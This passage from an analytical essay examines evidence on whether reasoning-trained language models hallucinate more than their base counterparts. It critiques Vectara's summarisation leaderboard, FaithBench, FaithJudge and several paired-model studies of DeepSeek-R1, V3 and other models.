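Vectara then tested whether R1's reasoning was causing the problem. For each article, it put R1's trace in V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. In a separate run, Vectara added only "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, and the rate fell to 1.5%.

These results count against the explanation that R1's traces bring in outside details that it then copies into its summaries. If that were the main cause, V3 should have copied some of the same details and its rate should have risen. But V3 may have ignored much of the trace. The fall to 3.3% amounts to only about six summaries, so R1's traces may have made no difference. The fall to 1.5% amounts to about 24 summaries, which is harder to explain by chance, and suggests that some explicit reasoning can help an instruction-tuned model keep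 to its source.

The experiment provides much less evidence about reasoning training. V3 wrote the final summary in both conditions, but training may have changed how R1 writes summaries. R1 could have learned to add helpful context regardless of what its trace contains. To test this, Vectara would have needed the reverse comparison, in which R1 writes summaries without a trace or from a trace that V3 produced. Varying the reasoning effort of a single model would also help separate the effect of the trace from that of the weights.

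Vectara concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause and guessed that the problem came from something in R1's training. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Ofer Mendelevitch, the company's head of developer relations, blamed fine-tuning. Mendelevitch said that developers who train a model to reason also have to maintain its other capabilities, and that DeepSeek "didn't do as good of a job on that". This explanation fits the experiment, but it would still mean that reasoning training, at least as DeepSeek did it, was responsible. Checking it would require summaries from successive stages of R1's training, such as before and after each round of reinforcement learning.

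### Human checks of R1 and V3

Vectara suspected that R1 was "overhelping", meaning that it added relevant information even when told to keep to the text, because R1 had added "South Korean" to its summary of the *Weekly Idol* passage. R1 made similar additions in other summaries. A passage about a police search described plants in "an elaborate grow house" near Ashbourne, and R1 wrote "cannabis grow house". It added that the 2011 film *Rio* was "animated". When a passage gave worldwide case and death counts as of 14 March without naming the disease, R1 supplied the name COVID-19.

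Vectara treats all of these as benign additions, but they don't carry the same risk. Few readers would object to "animated". "Cannabis" is a reasonable inference from "grow house", but it names an illegal drug in a report about an arrest, and an editor or lawyer would want to know that the source doesn't use it.

To find out how common such additions were, Vectara randomly selected 50 articles from those where HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then checked both summaries of each article:

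| | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a hallucination | 46 | 19 |
| Benign only | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

R1 produced more than twice as many hallucinated summaries as V3, but nearly all of the difference came from benign additions.

These counts can't be turned into hallucination rates, because the sample leaves out every article on which HHEM gave both summaries the same verdict. HHEM flagged about 143 of R1's summaries and 39 of V3's, so its verdicts differed on at most 182 of the roughly 1,000 articles, and the annotators saw none of the other 800 or more. The sample is also tilted against R1, because HHEM had flagged R1's summary in most of the articles where the verdicts differed. Some of the gap between 46 and 19 therefore comes from how Vectara chose the pairs.

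A sample made up mostly of R1 summaries that HHEM had flagged should contain an unusually large number of R1's serious errors, yet the last row shows that the annotators found only one more than in V3's summaries. This is weak evidence that R1 was not much worse than V3 at avoiding serious errors. To measure how often each model makes them, Vectara would need people to check the summaries of a random sample of all the articles.

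Vectara also compared the annotators' verdicts with those of HHEM and of a language model given three different grading prompts. The last two rows below, calculated from the counts above, show how often a grader would agree with the annotators if it gave every summary the same verdict.

| Grader | Agreement on R1 | Agreement on V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| Language model, simple question | 14% | 63% |
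| Language model, told to reason step by step | 17% | 67% |
| Language model, told to check each sentence | 78% | 62% |
| Flagging every summary | 92% | 38% |
| Passing every summary | 8% | 62% |

With the first two prompts, the language model did little better than a grader that passes everything. It seems to have accepted nearly all of R1's benign additions, which may explain why the FACTS graders found a much smaller gap between R1 and V3 than HHEM did. When told to check each sentence, it caught most of R1's additions, but on V3 it agreed with the annotators no more often than a grader that passes everything.

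HHEM had the best results of the four across both models, but its 88% was below the 92% that a grader would have reached by flagging every R1 summary. Vectara also measured how strongly each word affected HHEM's score in three examples, and reported that HHEM had picked out the right words, such as "animated" in the *Rio* summary.

HHEM also seems to have missed many of V3's hallucinations. If Vectara calculated the agreement rates on the same 50 pairs, HHEM must have passed between 40 and 46 of V3's summaries, and the annotators found hallucinations in 12 to 15 of those. V3's published rate of 3.9% may therefore be too low. However, HHEM had flagged R1's summary of every one of these articles, so the same share of errors may not apply to the rest.

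### FaithBench

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench, the source of the "benign" label, from the leaderboard's articles. It contains 750 summaries, with ten models each summarising the same 75 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked each unsupported phrase and gave it one of three labels, dividing the last into two kinds:

| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
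|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign | Missing from the source, but reasonable and acceptable to a reader | Tesla's Model S sells for $79,000 | Tesla makes the Model S |
| Unwanted, intrinsic | Contradicts the source | I ate the pizza | I threw the pizza away |
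| Unwanted, extrinsic | Neither supported by the source nor factual | I ordered a pizza | The pizza is delicious |

Even specialists struggled to agree on these labels. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. For summaries that were either fully consistent or unwanted, alpha was 0.75. It fell to 0.68 when benign summaries were added as a third group, and to 0.58 when questionable summaries were the third group instead and benign ones counted as consistent. The annotators reached these figures only after discussing their disagreements. When they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Other annotators might therefore have labelled more or fewer than 33 of R1's summaries as benign.

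A model's rank can change considerably depending on whether benign additions count as hallucinations. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had them in 48% of its summaries and tied for third among the ten models. When questionable and benign ones were included, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh. These rates are so high because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed. None of the ten models was a dedicated reasoning model like R1 or o1, so models can tend to add true details without that kind of training.

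FaithBench also shows how unreliable automatic graders can be on difficult cases. Bao and colleagues scored the graders by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a grader catches and the share of acceptable ones it passes. Guessing would score 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55%, and the best grader, a system that used GPT-4o to check each claim separately, scored 62%. Most graders typically erred by passing a summary with an unwanted hallucination.

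HHEM's 55% here is consistent with its better results on the R1 and V3 summaries. FaithBench counts benign additions as acceptable, so HHEM is marked wrong for flagging them, whereas Vectara's check of 50 pairs counted them as hallucinations. An open version of HHEM also helped to select the passages, which makes FaithBench especially hard for it. Tamber and colleagues found that this open version scored between 64% and 77% on three other sets of human-labelled summaries. Those scores are clearly better than guessing, but they leave room for errors that are large compared with the percentage point or two that can separate models on a leaderboard.

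### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues developed a grader, FaithJudge, to improve on HHEM. It prompts OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, with the article, the summary to be graded, and other models' summaries of the same article that people have already annotated. These examples show which mistakes models tend to make on that article and how people judged them. To test the method, the team had it grade each FaithBench summary using the other nine summaries of the same article as examples.

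FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with at most 69% for language models without the examples. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Its ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking. When all three kinds of hallucination counted, six of the 45 pairs of models were in the wrong order, compared with sixteen on Vectara's existing leaderboard.

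FaithJudge still had trouble with benign additions. It flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition and passed the other 50. When the team added "benign" as a separate label, FaithJudge applied it to only 10 of the 84. It therefore follows neither the strict standard, which would flag them all, nor the lenient one, which would pass them all. FaithJudge also works only for articles that already have annotated summaries, so users can't simply switch to new articles when the old ones become too easy or too familiar.

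Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge for a leaderboard that adds question answering and descriptions of businesses written from structured data to summarisation. Its results don't fit the idea that reasoning models are less faithful. In the figures they selected, R1-0528, a later version of R1, had a hallucination rate of 9.8%, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. These rates are shares of all responses and, unlike Vectara's, count invalid responses as hallucinations.

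Under HHEM, GPT-4o had a far lower hallucination rate than the original R1, at 1.5% against 14.3%. DeepSeek may have improved R1 between versions, and the tasks differ, but the change of grader could also matter a great deal because FaithJudge passes more than half of benign additions. The gap between GPT-4.1 and R1-0528 is also small, at about 11 responses, since the leaderboard has at most 525 test items.

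### The late 2025 leaderboard

By late 2025, the best models' scores on Vectara's original leaderboard had become similar. Vectara replaced the articles with a private set of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. The new prompt is stricter and includes the instruction "Summarize using only the information in the given passage. Do not infer." Models also may not use internal knowledge, must keep the summary within 20% of the article's length and are given a set sentence for refusing.

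Hallucination rates were much higher than before. Several prominent reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and models from Mistral and IBM had rates that were not much higher. Most models did worse on longer and more complex articles.

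Like the AA-Omniscience rankings, these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differ in size and generation as well as in how they reason, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much later model than R1. Summary length could also affect the results. The 20% limit allows very long summaries of the longest articles, and a model that writes longer summaries has more chances to make a mistake.

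It is also uncertain how accurately the grader, HHEM, judges summaries of long documents. FaithBench and the check of 50 pairs both used articles from the original leaderboard, and most FaithBench passages had fewer than 400 words, so neither measured how well HHEM judges a summary of a long technical manual. If HHEM wrongly flags more summaries when the article is long, some of the rise in hallucination rates comes from the grader's errors.

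### Do these tests measure hallucination or obedience?

One objection to Vectara's test is that it measures whether a model obeys the instruction to use only the supplied text. When R1 adds that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean, it breaks that instruction, but the statement is true. Someone who reads that R1 has a hallucination rate of 14.3% will probably imagine worse errors than this one.

The objection is strong for R1, since 33 of the 46 hallucinated summaries in the human check contained only benign additions. It does not cover the other 13, or GPT-4o's claim that Disclosure's song was on James Taylor's album. Some errors also look harmless until someone compares them with the source. Tamber and colleagues describe a news report about a chemical plant making paraxylene, "a reportedly carcinogenic chemical". Grok 3's summary called it "a carcinogenic chemical", stating as fact what the article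 had presented as reported. It also said that an earlier explosion had caused no casualties, when the article said only that none had been reported.

Vectara replies that many users need a model that keeps to the documents it is given. Its *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* explains that a RAG system retrieves documents and relies on a language model to answer from them. If the model doesn't keep to them, accurate retrieval does not guarantee an accurate answer. Suppose a company's new returns policy allows 60 days, but the model learned the old limit of 30 in training. The company supplies the new policy so that the model will use it instead of what it learned.

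This reply justifies testing for obedience, but not counting harmless additions and invented facts equally in a single rate. Publishing separate rates would let users decide which errors matter to them, but FaithJudge's difficulty with the "benign" label suggests that telling the two apart would still require human annotators.

The stricter prompt is also difficult to apply because summarising usually involves some inference. Rounding 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" is normal in a summary, but FaithBench's annotators sometimes disagreed about whether such changes were hallucinations. A model that followed "do not infer" literally might do best by copying sentences from the article. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only copied would technically avoid hallucinations, and their test does not measure whether a summary is useful.

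Vectara could test the objection by giving the same models the same articles with two prompts, one that forbids outside knowledge and one that allows it. If R1 and V3 added the same number of details when allowed to, their leaderboard gap would mostly reflect how well they follow the instruction. If R1 still added more, it would have a stronger general tendency to bring in outside knowledge, and people could check how often the extra details were true.

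## Reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

Leaderboard rankings mix the effect of reasoning training with other differences between models. A more direct method is to give the same test to a released reasoning model and the model it was built from, or a close relative of that model, and attribute the difference in scores to the training. Two university teams used this method in 2025 to compare R1 with V3 and reached opposite conclusions. Yao and colleagues found that R1 answered more factual questions correctly, while Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that R1 hallucinated more.

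### Twelve pairs on SimpleQA and TriviaQA

Yao and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an older and easier set of quiz questions. TriviaQA is a reading comprehension dataset with a text for each question, but the team left the texts out, so the models had to answer all 17,944 questions from memory. SimpleQA's 4,326 questions are harder because its creators used GPT-4's answers to select difficult ones.

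TriviaQA's usual scoring requires an exact match with the reference answer, which works badly for chatbots. One question asks which country the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two. The reference answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei, so exact matching would mark "Brunei" wrong. Yao and colleagues instead had Qwen3-32B, one of the models under test, compare each reply with the reference. Its instructions allow three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), but the team published only the share of correct answers:

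| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised + reinforcement | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | Same model, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B (chat) | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
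| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
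| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had both kinds of training improved on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, and MiMo answered two thirds fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. The five distilled models did worse on average, with losses ranging from 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B to 9.6 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though two of them improved on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues concluded that using both kinds of training in sequence reduces hallucination, while using only one tends to increase it.

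Some of these changes are too small to support any conclusion. On SimpleQA, a change of 0.6 points is about 26 questions, and the two models differ by that much or less in three of the 12 pairs. The large losses on TriviaQA are much too large to be due to chance, but hallucination may not account for all of them, since accuracy also falls when a model abstains or never reaches an answer.

### Repetition and mismatched answers

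To find out why the shorter recipes did worse, Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B look for two patterns in the wrong outputs of one model from each group. In the first, flaw repetition, the trace keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about fear, DeepMath-Zero produced near-identical versions of an invented quotation over and over and never gave an answer. In the second, think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one in the trace. A distilled Qwen model decided that Freddie Keppard had founded the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". (The reference answer is Keppard, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names are wrong.)

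| Share of wrong outputs with each pattern | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (supervised + reinforcement) | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement only) | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (distillation) | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Both patterns are more common in DeepMath-Zero than in GLM-4-Z1-32B, but they don't explain most errors. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA wrong, and 19% of those outputs showed one of the patterns, assuming none showed both, or about 12 in every 100 questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of these correctly, the patterns would account for only 12 of the 20 points it lost. Some of the 12 are loops with no final answer, which count as failures to respond rather than false claims.

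To check whether training had overwritten what the models knew, the team also measured how far each model's weights had moved from its counterpart's. Of the four models they measured, GLM-4-Z1-32B had moved most, almost 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero, which had moved least. Since DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA and GLM-4-Z1-32B gained nearly three, the amount of change alone can't explain the losses.

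### Calibration and probing

A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Yao and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by asking it each TriviaQA question ten times and measuring how often its replies matched the most common one. They then calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The counterparts' figures below are calculated from the differences the team reported.

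| | Counterpart | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (supervised + reinforcement) | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement only) | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (distillation) | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B (distillation) | 0.110 | 0.183 |

Calibration improved only in the GLM pair, which fits the team's conclusion about full training. But GLM-4-Z1-32B's counterpart was the worst calibrated of the four, and GLM-4-Z1-32B itself was hardly better calibrated than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The models also ran with different sampling settings, and less random sampling makes ten replies agree more often whether or not they are right.

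Finally, the team trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They reported that the probes became less accurate after reinforcement learning alone or distillation, and concluded that these models had partly lost internal information about their uncertainty. However, nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error. For example, the probe for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero has a reported accuracy of 15.5%, but the model answers 84.5% of the questions wrong, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would be 84.5% accurate. These figures therefore can't support the team's conclusion.

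### Six pairs on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA

Li and Ng compared R1 with V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and four distilled R1 models with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same size. They used three tests:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether each answer is truthful.
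- HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, and GPT-4 judges the answers.
- The question-answering part of HaluEval has 10,000 questions. The model sees two candidate answers to each and has to pick the correct one.

Li and Ng reported that the reasoning models hallucinated far more across the three tests than the models they were built from. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses that are untruthful or, for HaluEval, wrong. The table shows rates for three of their six pairs, calculated from the scores in their main results. It also includes OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which they tested but left out of the comparison.

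| Counterpart → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0% → 54.8% | 29.4% → 48.2% | 40.9% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% → 93.1% | 61.6% → 88.4% | 68.0% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.6% → 91.2% | 63.3% → 85.4% | 87.8% → 95.4% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 41.0% → 37.6% | 37.4% → 29.8% | 46.9% → 44.0% |

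In the last row, o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, contrary to the paper's conclusion, though the pair is a loose match because OpenAI has not said how closely the two models are related. When the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, its title had become *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, which these results don't support as a general rule.

The HaluEval rates also look wrong because they are worse than chance. Guessing between two answers would give a hallucination rate of 50%, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B picked the wrong answer or gave no valid answer 88% of the time. Even the two small instruction-tuned models did worse than guessing. The models may have preferred the false answers, which could sound more plausible, but many outputs may also have failed for reasons unrelated to facts. The prompt required models to put their reasoning and final answer in separate marked sections,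 and Li and Ng found incomplete or mismatched outputs among R1's errors. Li and Ng also sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0, whereas DeepSeek, in its own tests of R1, and Yao and colleagues used 0.6. A higher temperature makes a long reasoning trace more likely to go wrong.

Li and Ng then read 200 HaluEval responses in which V3 had picked the right answer and R1 the wrong one. The most common cause was a mistake in R1's reasoning trace. The second most common was correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, which Yao and colleagues found in at most 5% of wrong outputs. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer, then continued reasoning and changed it to a wrong one, which Li and Ng call overthinking.

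Li and Ng read only questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, so their check shows how R1 goes wrong but not that it goes wrong more often. R1 must also have correctly answered some questions that V3 got wrong, and reading those could have shown what the trace helped R1 get right. Li and Ng suspected that rewarding only final answers had left R1's intermediate reasoning unchecked, and they developed a theory and a training method from this idea.

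### Why the two studies disagree about R1 and V3

Hu and colleagues, who include Zijun Yao from the first study, write in their survey that the effect of full training on hallucination is debated. But both sets of results could be right, because the tests reward different behaviour.

One possible explanation is that R1 abstains less often than V3. Abstaining lowers accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Suppose V3 declined 20% of SimpleQA questions and R1 only 5%. Given their accuracies, V3 would be wrong on 56.2% and R1 on 66.5%, so R1 would give more correct answers and more false ones, as o3 did compared with o1. Answering more often would also lower R1's score on TruthfulQA. Neither team published abstention rates for R1 and V3, so this explanation is untested, but Yao and colleagues could check it using the grades they already have.

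Abstention doesn't explain the HaluEval results, because the model has to choose. The task is closer to grading an answer than to producing one. A model that can recall a fact unprompted might still reason its way to a plausible alternative when shown one, which would fit the overthinking that Li and Ng observed. However, R1's accuracy of 51.8% is so close to chance that formatting failures are at least as likely to be responsible.

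TruthfulQA also measures a different kind of knowledge from SimpleQA. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, so a model that recalls more of them will do better. TruthfulQA covers topics that many people get wrong, and the popular mistake may be more common in the pretraining text than the correction, so recalling more of that text won't necessarily improve a model's score.

The evidence is more consistent on Chinese questions. R1 did worse than V3 on HalluQA, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 also answered fewer questions correctly than V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA (63.7% against 68.0%). The results are also consistent across studies for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which did much worse than its counterpart on all five tests.

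### What else differs between the models

Yao and colleagues compared three of the four fully trained models with a chat model or with the same model in its non-thinking mode, but they compared the eight models in the other two groups with models they classed as pretrained networks. Instruction tuning can change the scores by itself, so the choice of comparison model can make reasoning training look better or worse. In Li and Ng's results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse than the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on all three tests, by almost ten points on HaluEval, although neither is a reasoning model. DeepSeek found the opposite on SimpleQA, where V3 scored 24.9% and V3-Base 20.1%. GLM-4-Z1-32B is a useful exception because Yao and colleagues compared it with a pretrained network and it still improved.

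In some of their pairs, Li and Ng compared a reasoning model with a model it was not built from. They paired the 7B and 1.5B distilled Qwen models with general-purpose Qwen2.5 chat models, but according to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), DeepSeek built both distilled models from Qwen2.5-Math, a series specialised for mathematics. The distilled 7B model's 97% hallucination rate on HalluQA could partly reflect what the model had lost, or never learned, before DeepSeek trained it on reasoning traces.

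Prompts also complicate the comparison. Yao and colleagues gave the pretrained models three worked examples, and gave chat models the same three for fairness. DeepSeek warns that such examples consistently worsen R1's performance, so using the same prompt may not make the comparison fair. The effect on R1 seems small, since it scored 1.6 points lower on SimpleQA than DeepSeek reported, and V3 scored 1.1 points lower. The examples may have reduced other reasoning models' scores more.

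Most of the models were also small. In 10 of the 12 pairs, both models answered less than 10% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so a loss of knowledge would be hard to measure. These results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use.

The subject matter of the training data may affect question-answering scores more than the reasoning does. Ettinger and colleagues tested this while preparing the data for Olmo 3's base model. They trained one version on a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning traces, and another on web text, questions and instructions. The first version scored 65.9 on a group of question-answering tests and 60.8 on mathematics, while the second scored 72.5 and 27.5. In a separate experiment, they added reasoning traces and instruction data to a broad mix without increasing its total size, and the question-answering score rose from 66.7 to 68.1. This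 suggests that the first version did worse on question answering because it had less general material. If so, a developer could avoid some of the loss by keeping factual questions in the training data. However, these experiments came before post-training, and reinforcement learning may have a different effect.

### Comparisons from one starting model

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, looked for studies that avoid these problems. A study had to make one specified change, such as a new reward, to one starting model and use the same questions and grader before and after. To show a trade-off, the change had to improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, each by more than a margin chosen in advance. None of the 58 sources they examined met this standard, even without the margins and the requirement to report uncertainty. They point out that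 this does not disprove the trade-off.

Two recent rankings differ in their results, and neither compares reasoning models with the models they were built from. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, found that reasoning models were often more likely than smaller general-purpose models to make up information about invented concepts. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, ranked GPT-5 in its thinking mode first among 37 models on Chinese-language tasks.

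DeepSeek's own records come closer, because they give SimpleQA scores for successive stages of R1's training. All of these models come from V3-Base:

| Model | Training stage | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining only | 20.1% | not reported |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning applied directly to V3-Base | 30.3% | 66.4% |
| R1 Dev1 | After the cold start | 17.8% | 58.8% |
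| R1 Dev2 | After the first round of reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| R1 Dev3 | After the larger supervised round | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| R1 | After the final round of reinforcement learning | 30.1% | 63.7% |

R1-Zero had no cold start, like the models that did worst in the first study, yet it answered ten more questions in every hundred correctly than V3-Base. On the English test, both rounds of reinforcement learning on the way to R1 raised accuracy, by 10.4 and 5.2 points, and the lowest score came straight after the cold start. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning damages recall unless a supervised stage comes first. MiMo's and DeepMath-Zero's losses may instead be due to their size or their particular training. The final round of reinforcement learning had opposite effects on the two tests of recall, raising accuracy on the English one and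 lowering it on the Chinese one. That round included harmlessness training, which may have made R1 decline more questions.

Training experiments from 2026 give further reason to doubt that reinforcement learning by itself is to blame. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares several training methods, each applied to the same three small models, with the aim of improving direct factual recall:

| Correct answers | TriviaQA: start | TriviaQA: supervised | TriviaQA: reinforcement | SimpleQA: start | SimpleQA: reinforcement |
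|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9% | 57.7% | 65.9% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

Reinforcement learning added 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA, more than supervised training did for any of the three. But DeepMath-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, lost 20 points on the same test. The effect therefore seems to depend heavily on what the training rewards. Scores on SimpleQA barely changed, perhaps because small models never learned most of the facts it covers.

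*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gain in a model that already reasons. Reinforcement learning on recall questions raised the model's exact-match rate on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, from 7.5% to 17.0%. A second measure, Ex-Recall, rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%, so part of the improvement may come from how the model phrased its answers.

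A model can become more accurate while also learning new false claims, since a trace with an invented fact can still earn full reward. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tests whether models memorise such facts, which appeared in 25% to 55% of the sentences in their traces. After reinforcement learning, models recalled the false facts they had produced during training far more readily than before. For comparison, the study used a separate set of false facts held out of training. This is evidence that the training itself causes harm, and the effect appeared across several model families and sizes. However, a model could memorise many particular false statements and still give fewer wrong answers overall.

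The Olmo 3 family would allow a fuller test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures how varied the outputs are from 13 of the family's 7B checkpoints, including the pretrained network, each stage of the Think model, and a version that had only reinforcement learning. Running SimpleQA on the same checkpoints, with wrong answers and abstentions counted separately, would show at which stage a model starts to guess more.

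## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model

Many recent models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so researchers can give one model the same questions in both modes. Both modes share the same weights and training data, which removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between models such as R1 and V3. In Qwen3, for example, the user can turn reasoning off by including an empty reasoning block in the prompt, so the model goes straight to its answer.

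However, this comparison can't show how reasoning training changed the model. Suppose a model answered 60% of a set of questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 50% afterwards, with reasoning on or off. The two modes would score the same, even though training had lowered the model's accuracy by ten percentage points.

Switching reasoning on or off can also change things other than the reasoning trace. Developers may have trained the two modes on different examples, and one mode may have learned to abstain more readily. Experimenters sometimes use different prompts, sampling settings or length limits for the two modes.

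### Closed-book questions with and without a trace

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested six models with reasoning on and off. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. One FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The usual prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-4o mini graded the replies and disagreed with human graders on only 2 of the 300 that the team checked.

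The table gives the SimpleQA results with reasoning off and then on. The first three columns are shares of all questions, and the last two are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
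| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5 improved by every measure. It answered more questions, got twice as many right and gave far fewer wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell much further, from 77% of questions to 30%, but this was because it had mostly stopped answering, and it got slightly fewer questions right. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more questions, and its wrong answers rose by 19 points. It also got more questions right, so an answer from it was about as likely to be wrong as before.

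On FRAMES, reasoning raised the accuracy of all six models. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 10.4% of questions to 15.4%, so by that measure it hallucinated more. It also attempted many more questions with reasoning, having abstained on 75% of them without it, and the share of its attempts that were wrong fell from 42% to 19%. Few users would prefer the version that abstained on most questions.

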